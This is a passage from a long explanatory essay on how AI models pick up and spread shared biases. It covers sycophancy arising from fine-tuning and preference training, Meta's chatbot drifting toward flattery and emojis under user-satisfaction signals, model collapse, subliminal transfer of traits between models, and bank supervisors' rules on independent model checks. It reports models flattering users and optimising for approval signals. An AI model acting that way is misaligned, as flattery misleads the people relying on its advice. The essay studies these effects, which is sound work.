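Raters' preferences may not be where most sycophancy comes from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After learning from ordinary text, each model went through fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers, and only then through preference training. On a test of flattery and evasiveness in personal advice, the models gave sycophantic answers this often:

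| Model | After ordinary text | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Almost all of the increase came from the example answers. The researchers also ran two other tests, and preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine total comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The developers had also used 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons.

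This is consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training can either increase or reduce sycophancy. Yang and colleagues even found some support for it, since the answers that raters or AI judges preferred were somewhat more sycophantic on average than those they rejected. But Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that cleaning up the preference data wouldn't be enough to remove sycophancy from models like these.

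The biggest uncertainty is where the example answers came from. Larger models wrote many of them, and those models had already been through preference training. Raters' preferences could therefore have reached the small models secondhand, much as the goblins reached GPT-5.5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because the makers of the larger models don't publish their training methods. If it happened, a company that carefully fixed its own ratings could still import sycophancy from a competitor. (A later section covers models that learn from text that other models wrote.)

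### Meta's experience with user ratings

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to chat more and trained programs to predict signs of satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes.

These predictions agreed fairly well with the preferences of trained raters, but their faults made them unsafe to train on directly. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the program learned to favor flattery. Users often don't rate a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer, so the program also learned to favor long answers over questions. Meta used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

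Training pushed Version 12 too far. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on Meta's internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a trial with real users, a measure of how much active users chatted fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning. Comparing them was useful, even though both are imperfect, because they were trained on different data.

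Version 12 also used far too many emojis, and Meta reduced them over the next three versions by changing its training data and its instructions to raters. Hiding emojis from the reward model hadn't been enough. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Other repairs went well. Meta cut overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" by 60%. The chatbot also answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model favored English. New training data reduced these failures from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases.

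All these quirks annoyed users or were easy to count. Flattery that keeps people chatting would have looked like success. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% in the first version to about 60% in the last. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may be one, but the measure counts both warmth and flattery as positive.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Complaints work best on quirks that people both notice and dislike, such as answering in the wrong language. People often neither notice nor dislike sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants frequently described the chatbot that took their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

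A wrong share forecast is even harder to notice, because people rate an answer before they can check it. An investor who asks ChatGPT about a company in Shenzhen may give an optimistic forecast a thumbs-up within a minute and lose money on it a year later. By then the rating may already have helped to train the next model. If investors like good news about shares they own, their ratings will favor optimism whether or not it is justified. More users don't help, because a million such ratings would only make OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

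Retraining can still remove a bias like this if someone other than the users finds it. Before each release, a company could compare its model's share forecasts with another model's and with actual prices, as Cao and colleagues did. But it would have to decide in advance to run this test and to trust the result over its users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI received a warning from its own testers but followed the users' ratings.

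## What happens when models learn from text that models wrote

After a company trains a bias out of its model, later versions can pick it up again from text that other models wrote. Suppose ChatGPT makes an overly optimistic forecast about a company in Shenzhen and an investor posts it on her blog. Developers collect training text from the public web, so the post may end up in the training data for the next models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. OpenAI's goblins spread in a similar way, through answers that the company reused as training examples. The investor would also pass on the bias if she believed the forecast and wrote an optimistic article in her own words.

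Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI by August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for errors in their AI-detection software. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in 2023 and 2024. It was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia's, and 27.5% on the least linked, which include many small businesses' sites. Developers choose which pages to train on, so the share of AI-written text in training data could be quite different.

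### When an inherited bias settles and when it grows

The first section's formula for compounding errors applies here if each round is a new generation of models:

new bias = a × old bias + b

The fresh bias b comes from other causes, such as missing news. We can think of the carry-over fraction a as w × k, where w is the share of training text that models wrote and k is how much a model exaggerates the slant of the text it learns from.

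Say b makes share forecasts 2% too high and k is 2. If models wrote 25% of the training text, a is 0.5 and the bias settles at 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4%. If they wrote 55%, a is 1.1 and the bias keeps growing:

| Generation | Bias if models wrote 25% of the text | Bias if models wrote 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 31.9% |

Suppose developers add the missing news, so that b falls to zero. In the first case, the remaining bias halves with every generation. In the second, it still grows by a tenth with every generation, even though its original cause is gone. The value of k is invented, and no real bias could grow like this forever, if only because readers would eventually notice forecasts that were 30% too high.

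### Replacing human text or adding to it

Researchers first worried about a different danger, model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The best-known paper is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Rare things disappear first. If one text in a million mentions some fact, and a model learns this frequency perfectly and then writes a million texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a model trained only on those texts can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

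Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this assumes each generation's text replaces everything before it, but in practice new text is added to the old. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set, and used that set to train the next model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse. When the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones, the models did as well as before or better. Image models did less well. Even when earlier images were kept, the models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses, though the faces still varied.

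The mathematics shows why adding works. After i rounds, the newest text is only one part in i of the total, so its random error counts for 1/i as much. Random errors partly cancel, so their squares add up, and

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never reaches 1.65. The models' average squared error therefore stays below 1.65 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' calculation leaves out constant bias, for which the arithmetic is less reassuring. If every generation adds the same bias b in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the total is b times

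1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which has no limit. In multiples of the first model's error:

| Each new model learns from | Random error (squared) after 10 generations | After 100 | Constant bias after 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| The original human text and all earlier models' text | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Keeping the old human text therefore stops random error from building up but only slows the growth of a shared bias. If each generation also adds as much new, unbiased human text as the models write, the bias settles at twice b.

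Later theory mostly supports Gerstgrasser and colleagues, with conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs cases where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated text can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of model-written data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

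These results conflict less than they seem to. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts at least eight definitions of collapse in the literature. A model whose error stays bounded has avoided collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, even if more data no longer improves the model.

So far, models haven't become worse overall. AI text grew from almost nothing to a quarter of web pages in about four years, and toward the end of that period Metaculus's bots caught up with professional forecasters. But a model can become more accurate on average while keeping a bias on some kinds of question.

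### Less variety or a slant in one direction

Restoring variety to a model's answers may not correct their bias. Suppose human analysts' forecasts for a share range from 80 to 120 and average 100, while a model's range from 105 to 115 and average 110. Making the model's forecasts more varied might widen their range to 90 to 130 but leave their average at 110. Subtracting 10 from each of the original forecasts would correct the average but wouldn't restore the missing high and low forecasts.

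A bias can also grow while variety hardly changes. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 28,000 short biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote a new version of each biography from its opening words, and they trained it on the results. After five rounds, their measure of how unequally the model recognized men and women in the same profession rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Its errors increasingly followed stereotypes about professions such as nurse and professor, while the variety of its vocabulary changed relatively little.

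Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before quality visibly falls. This first experiment is weak evidence for that order, because the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 42% to 32%, where guessing would get 25%. A second version, which started each round from a fresh copy of the model, is more convincing, because the bias measure rose to 17.9 while the knowledge score fell only to 39%. In a third version, the bias rose and then fell back as the knowledge score dropped to the level of guessing. All three versions used one small model that learned mostly from its own text.

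Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of change on the real web in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They estimated that AI had written or helped to write 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025. The AI sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. But months with more AI text did not have significantly more false statements.

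A cheerful tone isn't an error, and many AI-written sites may be advertising, which was always cheerful. The tone would matter if a model trained on unusually upbeat descriptions of companies made more optimistic forecasts for their shares, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### AI that learns too quickly from the people it advises

Frequent retraining sounds like a good way to correct mistakes, but it also tightens the loop between a model and its users. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, work out when this makes a population's beliefs worse. In their theory, everyone starts with one piece of evidence about some quantity, such as a company's value. The evidence is right on average, so the best estimate is a simple average of it all. People then keep adjusting their views towards those of the people they listen to and towards the AI's answer:

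person's next view = (1 − β) × average view of people they listen to + β × AI's answer

AI's next answer = ρ × its last answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's views

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI, and a low ρ means that the AI updates quickly.

For example, take a majority group twice the size of a minority, where people are ten times as likely to be connected to any given member of their own group as to an outsider. The majority's evidence should get 67% of the weight in the final consensus. Without AI it gets 78%, because people in the larger group have more connections. Now add an AI that gives the majority two thirds of the weight in its training, which matches the majority's share of the population. By the paper's formula, the majority's evidence ends up with this much weight:

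| How much people rely on the AI (β) | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 72% | 69% |
| 10% in the majority, 50% in the minority | 81% | 73% |

With slow updating, the AI improves on 78% in both cases. With fast updating, it helps in the first case but does harm in the second, because the minority mostly hears the AI repeat the majority's views.

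The paper's main theorem generalizes this. Developers don't know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI, so they need training weights that work across a range of possibilities. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, no range of weights, however narrow, beats having no AI in all of those possibilities, but such a range exists below that speed. Deliberately favoring the minority isn't dependable either. In one version of the model, it helps when the groups are moderately separate but does harm when they are well mixed or almost cut off from each other.

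The theorem doesn't establish whether retraining every month or every year is too fast. It also assumes that the truth never changes and that people get no new evidence after the start. In a real market, a rarely retrained AI would give outdated answers, and users would learn something from each new set of company accounts. If the original evidence were biased, the AI could at best reproduce that bias accurately.

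A second theorem compares one global AI with several local ones, each trained on the people who know about its topic. The global AI does worse on at least one topic, because it is assumed to apply the same training weights to all of them. Giving more weight to people in Shenzhen improves its answers about Shenzhen companies but worsens its answers about American ones. The assumption of identical weights is probably too strict for a real language model, which could learn to rely on Chinese newspapers for Chinese companies and American newspapers for American ones. But ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese shares suggest that a global model doesn't always do this well.

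### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Models can also inherit traits from text that doesn't mention those traits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to favor the same animal, an effect known as subliminal learning.

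Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on both models having the same starting weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A small step towards imitating the teacher's number lists then also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, mostly with small Pythia models. They counted how often a student's liking for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student:

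| Teacher and student | Share of students | Typical increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A student model can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated text even if the two don't share a base model, but the effect is then usually very small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the teacher's preference affects that text partly through features specific to the teacher model.

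Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. They also found that it mostly vanished when the hidden instructions at the top of a conversation differed from those used in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the first claim in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A student trained on about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest add-on, and 3% of the time when they trained the whole model. But training the whole model also passed on the preference when the students had far more data, and Tang and colleagues saw the effect with whole-model training too.

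Deleting every answer that mentions a bias might not keep that bias out of a new model trained on the remaining answers. This matters most within one company, which may train a new model on answers from another version of the same base model. For rival companies, the greater risk is bias passed on through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed between different model families through ordinary written answers, even after researchers had filtered out every reference to it they could detect. Later investigation found subtle traces of the preference that people could often spot by reading the answers.

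### Words that people stopped using

People noticed the loop in vocabulary and partly broke it. In March and April 2024, researchers pointed out that words ChatGPT favored, such as "delve" and "intricate", were spreading through scientific writing. Both words began to decline almost immediately in abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, according to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025). Geng and Trotta believe authors were avoiding words that had become embarrassing. Other researchers credited a new ChatGPT model, but Geng and Trotta think its release in May came too late to explain the decline.

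"Significant", another word ChatGPT uses often, kept spreading, probably because it is too common to reveal that someone used AI. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) report in *Beyond Via* that newer models have dropped "delve" but often put "via" and "beyond" in titles, and both words have become more common in real titles since 2025. In journals from the publisher MDPI, the share of articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026).

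Overused words were an easy case because anyone can recognize and delete them. An author who takes a wrong claim from a chatbot can correct it only if she knows it is wrong, and few readers will mock her for it.

### Filters, labels and fresh evidence

The most direct way to weaken the loop is to keep models' text out of the training data. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) treats models and collections of text as two populations that infect each other and finds that the ability to detect AI text affects the spread more than any other factor. Detection also matters in the recursion. If models wrote 55% of the available text, a filter that removed 70% of their text and 2% of the human text would reduce models' share to 27%. With k at 2, the bias would then settle at about 4.4% instead of growing.

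Real filters may not do this well. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o mini revise scientific abstracts, and Binoculars, a leading detector, gave the revisions nearly the same scores as the originals. When Visokay and colleagues tested Binoculars on languages other than English, it caught only 15% of AI text. A developer who used it to filter Chinese business news would leave nearly all the AI articles in the data.

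Labels could help where detection fails. Dolezal and colleagues think watermarks in AI text are too easy to get around, and suggest cryptographic proof that a person wrote something. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (2026), an opinion article, proposes tags on answers that build on earlier AI output. It addresses cases where people paste one model's answer into another for a second opinion, which can pass on a mistake within minutes, without retraining. Either kind of label would show who or what produced the words, but not whether a human author got her opinion from a chatbot.

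Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove in *From Collapse to Improvement* that a steady supply of true data can prevent collapse, and under some conditions lets models recover the truth completely. This can work even if the share of true data shrinks over time and developers can't tell which data is true.

But someone has to keep producing that data, and people may have little reason to. In the model by Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, people switch to AI until its falling quality cancels out its convenience. With one set of the paper's numbers, half of them end up using AI, and the average payoff drops from 2.5 to 2.25. The model assumes that heavy use makes AI worse, which hasn't happened overall so far.

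Human text also isn't necessarily true data in Bakshi and Chakraborty's sense. Spiro's forecasting study suggested that models learned some of their biases from people. Many people also now repeat what they read in model output. Text from before 2022 contains almost no AI writing, but it doesn't show which factories in Shenzhen closed last month. For that, developers need reports from people who went to look, or records such as company accounts and loan repayments.

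## The view that diversity must be built in deliberately

On the third view, markets and institutions can correct a shared bias as long as enough people keep forming independent judgements, for example by going to look at factories themselves. But too few people will do this unless someone requires it or pays for it.

### Who pays for a second opinion

Suppose 20 banks lend to the same kinds of exporters, and one of them could keep its own separately built credit model for $2 million a year. When its loan terms differ from theirs, the other banks recheck their own. If this saves each bank $300,000 a year, the model is worth $6 million a year to the group. But its owner gets only $300,000 of that, so it drops the model and uses the popular one. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because people can get it without paying for it.

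In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring theorem, each firm gains by switching to the shared algorithm, even though both would do better if neither switched. The investor who follows a usually accurate model and the analyst who keeps quiet to protect her reputation are also behaving sensibly. Urging people to think for themselves won't change much if doing so leaves them worse off.

Medicine already pays for some independent evidence in this way. An American government institute, for example, sponsored the trial that exposed flecainide.

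The argument is weaker where a model's owner can profit from being right. If the bank with its own model can earn another $1.7 million by lending to good exporters whom its rivals refuse, it will keep the model even if no rule requires it to. This is plausible in lending and share trading, but much less so in medical or policy advice, where there is usually no way to bet against a wrong answer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

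From the 1970s, engineers who needed very reliable software hoped to make programs fail independently by having several teams write the same program without talking to one another. The system would then follow the majority of the programs. In "An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming" (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

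Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs that used radar readings to decide whether a simplified missile-defense system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million simulated cases.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if they were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The published counts give these averages:

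| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | about 700 |
| Majority vote of three programs | about 37 |
| Majority vote of three, if failures were independent | about 1 |

Voting made the system about 19 times as reliable, a worthwhile gain, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected it to be more than 600 times as reliable.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a likely explanation in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular case. Even if the programmers never communicate,

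chance that two programs both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is positive whenever some cases are harder than others. Say a tenth of cases are hard, and programs fail on 21% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones. Each program fails on 3% of cases overall. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.09% of cases, but here they both fail on 0.45%.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this in 1989 to programs built by different methods. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If a different tenth of the cases is hard for the second method, both programs fail on only 0.05% of cases, which is less than if their failures were independent. Making the teams use different methods is therefore more useful than keeping them apart.

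The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed the method at UCLA, and his colleagues objected that the students hadn't followed UCLA's stricter procedures for specifying, developing and testing such programs. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had not rejected the method, only the assumption of independence that people used to calculate its safety. The critics' objections are a good reason to doubt that the tenfold figure applies to professional software, but they don't justify expecting no overlap, since even careful teams find the same cases hard.

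### Buying from several AI companies

The students shared a specification and probably much of their education. Rival AI companies have more in common, including large amounts of web text and similar training methods. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between models in Google's Gemini family. In October 2025, members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of firms and officials, warned that similar models "even across different vendors" could produce correlated errors (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2025).

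A second vendor is still useful, as voting was in Knight and Leveson's experiment. It protects against an outage, a bad update or a quirk of one company's training. But it helps little with cases that are hard for every vendor's model, and not at all with news that none of the models has.

Some of the variety may also be only apparent, since three lending products with different brands can all run on one company's model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, warns in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. A bank that bought two products built on different models could therefore end up using the same model for both.

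Counting vendors is therefore a poor test of diversity. A bank could instead test each product on the same 2,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows. If each of three products is wrong on 10% of the loans and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong on about two loans. If all three are wrong on the same 60, the bank is getting much less variety than it is paying for. Some of the overlap will come from loans that are hard for anyone to judge, but those are also the loans on which the bank most needs a second opinion.

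Sending each question to the vendor that handles it best is also useful only if the vendors' systems have different strengths. Bhatt and colleagues compare the best possible choice among several systems with a random choice. If two systems are both 80% accurate on business loans and on mortgages, a bank gains nothing by choosing between them. If one is 90% accurate on business loans and 70% on mortgages, and the other is the reverse, a bank that always picks the better system for each type of loan gets 90% accuracy, compared with 80% if it picks at random.

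Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests looking for a second system that works differently from the first. For the bank with risky exporters, a simple statistical model fitted to its own repayment records may complement a chatbot better than another chatbot would.

### What bank supervisors ask for

A challenger model is a second, separately built model run alongside the one in use to expose its errors. The Financial Stability Board describes a lender that adopts a machine-learning model it can't fully explain and keeps its older model running to compare their results.

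In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 but kept the idea of "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The guidance covers models from vendors and recommends that banks consider what could go wrong with several models at once, for example because they rely on the same data.

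But the new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which American regulators plan to ask banks for information about, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks. By contrast, state attorneys general want Congress to extend oversight, as Pape (2026) reported in September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

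In the UK, independent validation is one of five principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that are permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and it covers all the models that inform their business decisions, whatever the technology and whoever built them. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, the regulator extended the standard to stress-testing models in April 2026.

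EU law also requires banks to validate the internal models they use to calculate capital, and it comes closest to regulating similarity between firms. Under Article 78 of the 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, banks apply their models to the same sample portfolios, and supervisors compare the results. Supervisors must pay particular attention to approaches with unusually high or low diversity, and must avoid corrections that cause herding.

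| | Independent validation | Generative AI | Comparison of models across firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Recommended | Excluded | No |
| UK | Expected of banks with approved internal models | Included if it informs business decisions | No general requirement |
| EU | Required for internal capital models | Only where a capital model uses it | Yes, for capital models |
| Financial Stability Board's draft | Recommended, in proportion to risk | Included | No, each firm manages its own dependence |

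Even the EU comparison is better suited to finding one overly optimistic bank than an error that all the banks share. If 19 banks expect exporters to default on 2% of their loans and one expects 1%, that bank will have to justify its estimate. If all 20 expect 2% and the true figure is 6%, the low diversity might prompt a question, but only repayment records would show the error.

In these rules, "independent" also describes the people who check the model. A validator can work in a separate department, report to a different boss and have no stake in the model, and still ask the same chatbot the developers used whether the model's assumptions are reasonable. That review would probably count as independent under the rules, although its errors could be very similar to the developers'.

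Supervisors are aware of the wider problem. At a June 2026 meeting, members of the Bank of England's AI consortium said that slow-moving correlated errors might become visible only when someone compares firms (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). These were members' views, not official policy. The Bank is also working with foreign authorities to simulate when AI traders would herd. Lately, however, much of the attention has gone to cybersecurity. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in October, in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that American regulators have been asking banks about Chinese technology, AI agents in cyber defense and control of autonomous systems.

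### Several models from one set of data

Rival lenders that have to learn from the same data may still be able to train models that fail on different people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out when this is possible. They studied the chance that several models all get the same person wrong, which for a loan applicant could mean a refusal from every bank.

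Sometimes the fault lies in the data. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays reliably but looks risky on paper. The chance that a random sample of n borrowers contains nobody from this group is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 37% for 1,000 borrowers. In that case the models have no evidence about the group and may all refuse its members, however many models the banks train. Getting the chance below 1% takes about 4,600 borrowers. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for faults like this, there is in general no substitute for more data.

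At other times the fault comes from random choices during training, and then retraining on the same data can help. Let q be the chance that one trained model gets a particular person wrong. Let ρ be the chance that its prediction for that person changes when the developer keeps the random choices fixed but draws a different sample of data. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the chance that k models are all wrong is at most

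(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, three models are all wrong at once at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of samples. But training methods this stable need a great deal of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to give each model its own share of the data, unless the developer needs the stability for some other reason.

Training models on separate parts of the data makes each one less accurate, but can make it rarer for all of them to fail on the same person. Suppose a model trained on all the data is wrong about 4% of applicants, and two models trained on half the data each are wrong about 6%. If two banks share the stronger model, both are wrong about the same 4% of applicants. If each bank instead uses one of the weaker models, and those models fail together five times as often as they would if their errors were independent, both banks are wrong about 1.8% of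 applicants.

The formal result behind this advice covers only yes-or-no decisions for which a perfect rule exists. The advice also can't help when the whole dataset has the same gap. If ChatGPT's developers split a collection of American newspapers in half and trained a model on each half, both models would lack the Chinese news.

In this example, banks might not split their data voluntarily, because splitting it raises each bank's own error rate from 4% to 6%, while much of the benefit goes to applicants who get a second chance at another bank.

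### When a less accurate second judge is worth adding

Critics of deliberate diversity point out that any alternative to the best model is, by definition, worse. Whether a worse model is still worth adding depends on how much its errors differ from those of the best model.

Suppose the main model's errors have a typical size of s₁, a second judge's have a typical size of s₂, the correlation between them is r, and neither is biased. If the second judge gets weight w in the average, the variance of the average is

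(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂

Starting from w = 0, adding a little weight lowers this if

r < s₁/s₂

A judge whose errors are twice as large as the model's therefore deserves some weight if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If the judge's errors are only 1.5 times as large, the correlation can be as high as 0.67.

In this example, the main model's typical error is 10. The first alternative is an equally good AI model whose errors correlate with the main model's at 0.77, the average that Spiro measured. The other two are human analysts with invented but plausible numbers. Each second judge gets equal weight with the main model:

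| Second judge | Typical error | Correlation with the model | Typical miss, no bias | Typical miss if AI models are 10 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Another AI model | 10 | 0.77 | 9.4 | 13.7 |
| Good analyst | 15 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Weaker analyst | 20 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 12.6 |

If the AI models share no bias, the second model is the best addition, and giving the weaker analyst equal weight makes the estimate worse. (With the ideal weight of 26%, the good analyst would reduce the typical miss to 9.0.) But if the models share a bias that the analysts don't have, adding even the weaker analyst improves the estimate more than adding the second model.

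Nobody knows in advance which column applies, but the weaker analyst can help the bank find out. Her forecasts will be about 10 lower than the model's on average, and about 36 companies would be enough to show the difference, by the formula for detecting a bias given in the section on outcomes. Comparing the model with the second AI model would show no difference. The bank can't tell from the gap who is wrong, but it can tell where to check the facts.

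This also weakens the objection about cost. A bank can detect a bias this large by getting a second judgement on only a small random sample of loans, from somebody who hasn't seen the model's answer.

### Dissenters who mean it

Organizations have long tried to get independent judgement by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favored option. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement. In "Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent" (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissent by one group member with the same position argued as an assigned role. They tested three versions of the role, which differed in whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the role.

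Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey got a similar result with 201 employees and managers in "Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making" (2002). Groups of three tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

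These experiments involved only people, and they measured how widely people thought and searched, not whether they reached the right answer. Still, they raise doubts about an easy way to get dissent from AI, which is to tell a model to argue the other side. Such instructions do make some difference, since giving copies of one model different roles lowered the correlation between their errors in the market that Begin and colleagues built. But a chatbot told to be skeptical about a Shenzhen company still hasn't read the local newspapers. It can give general reasons for doubt, whereas a loan officer who has visited the company's factory may know that it closed.

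### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People with different evidence may disregard it once they see the model's answer. One remedy is to make them commit to an answer first. In "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Together, the three designs reduced how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing them its advice and an explanation. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

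Professionals who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice can also become too stubborn. In "Who Goes First?" (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

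A more recent trial found that whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first had no clear effect on accuracy. In "From Tool to Teammate" (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. Clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

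On those figures, an individual patient has little reason to care who goes first. But the trial compared clinicians' accuracy, while shared bias depends on how similar their errors are, and accuracy and similarity can move in opposite directions.

Suppose many loan officers estimate the losses on a group of loans. Each officer's errors have a typical size of 20 and correlate at 0.1 with those of other officers. The AI's typical error is 10 and unrelated to theirs. An officer who cares only about her own accuracy should then move 80% of the way from her first estimate to the AI's:

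| | Typical miss, one officer | Typical miss, average of a very large group | Correlation between officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 20.0 | 6.3 | 0.10 |
| After moving 80% towards the AI | 8.9 | 8.1 | 0.82 |

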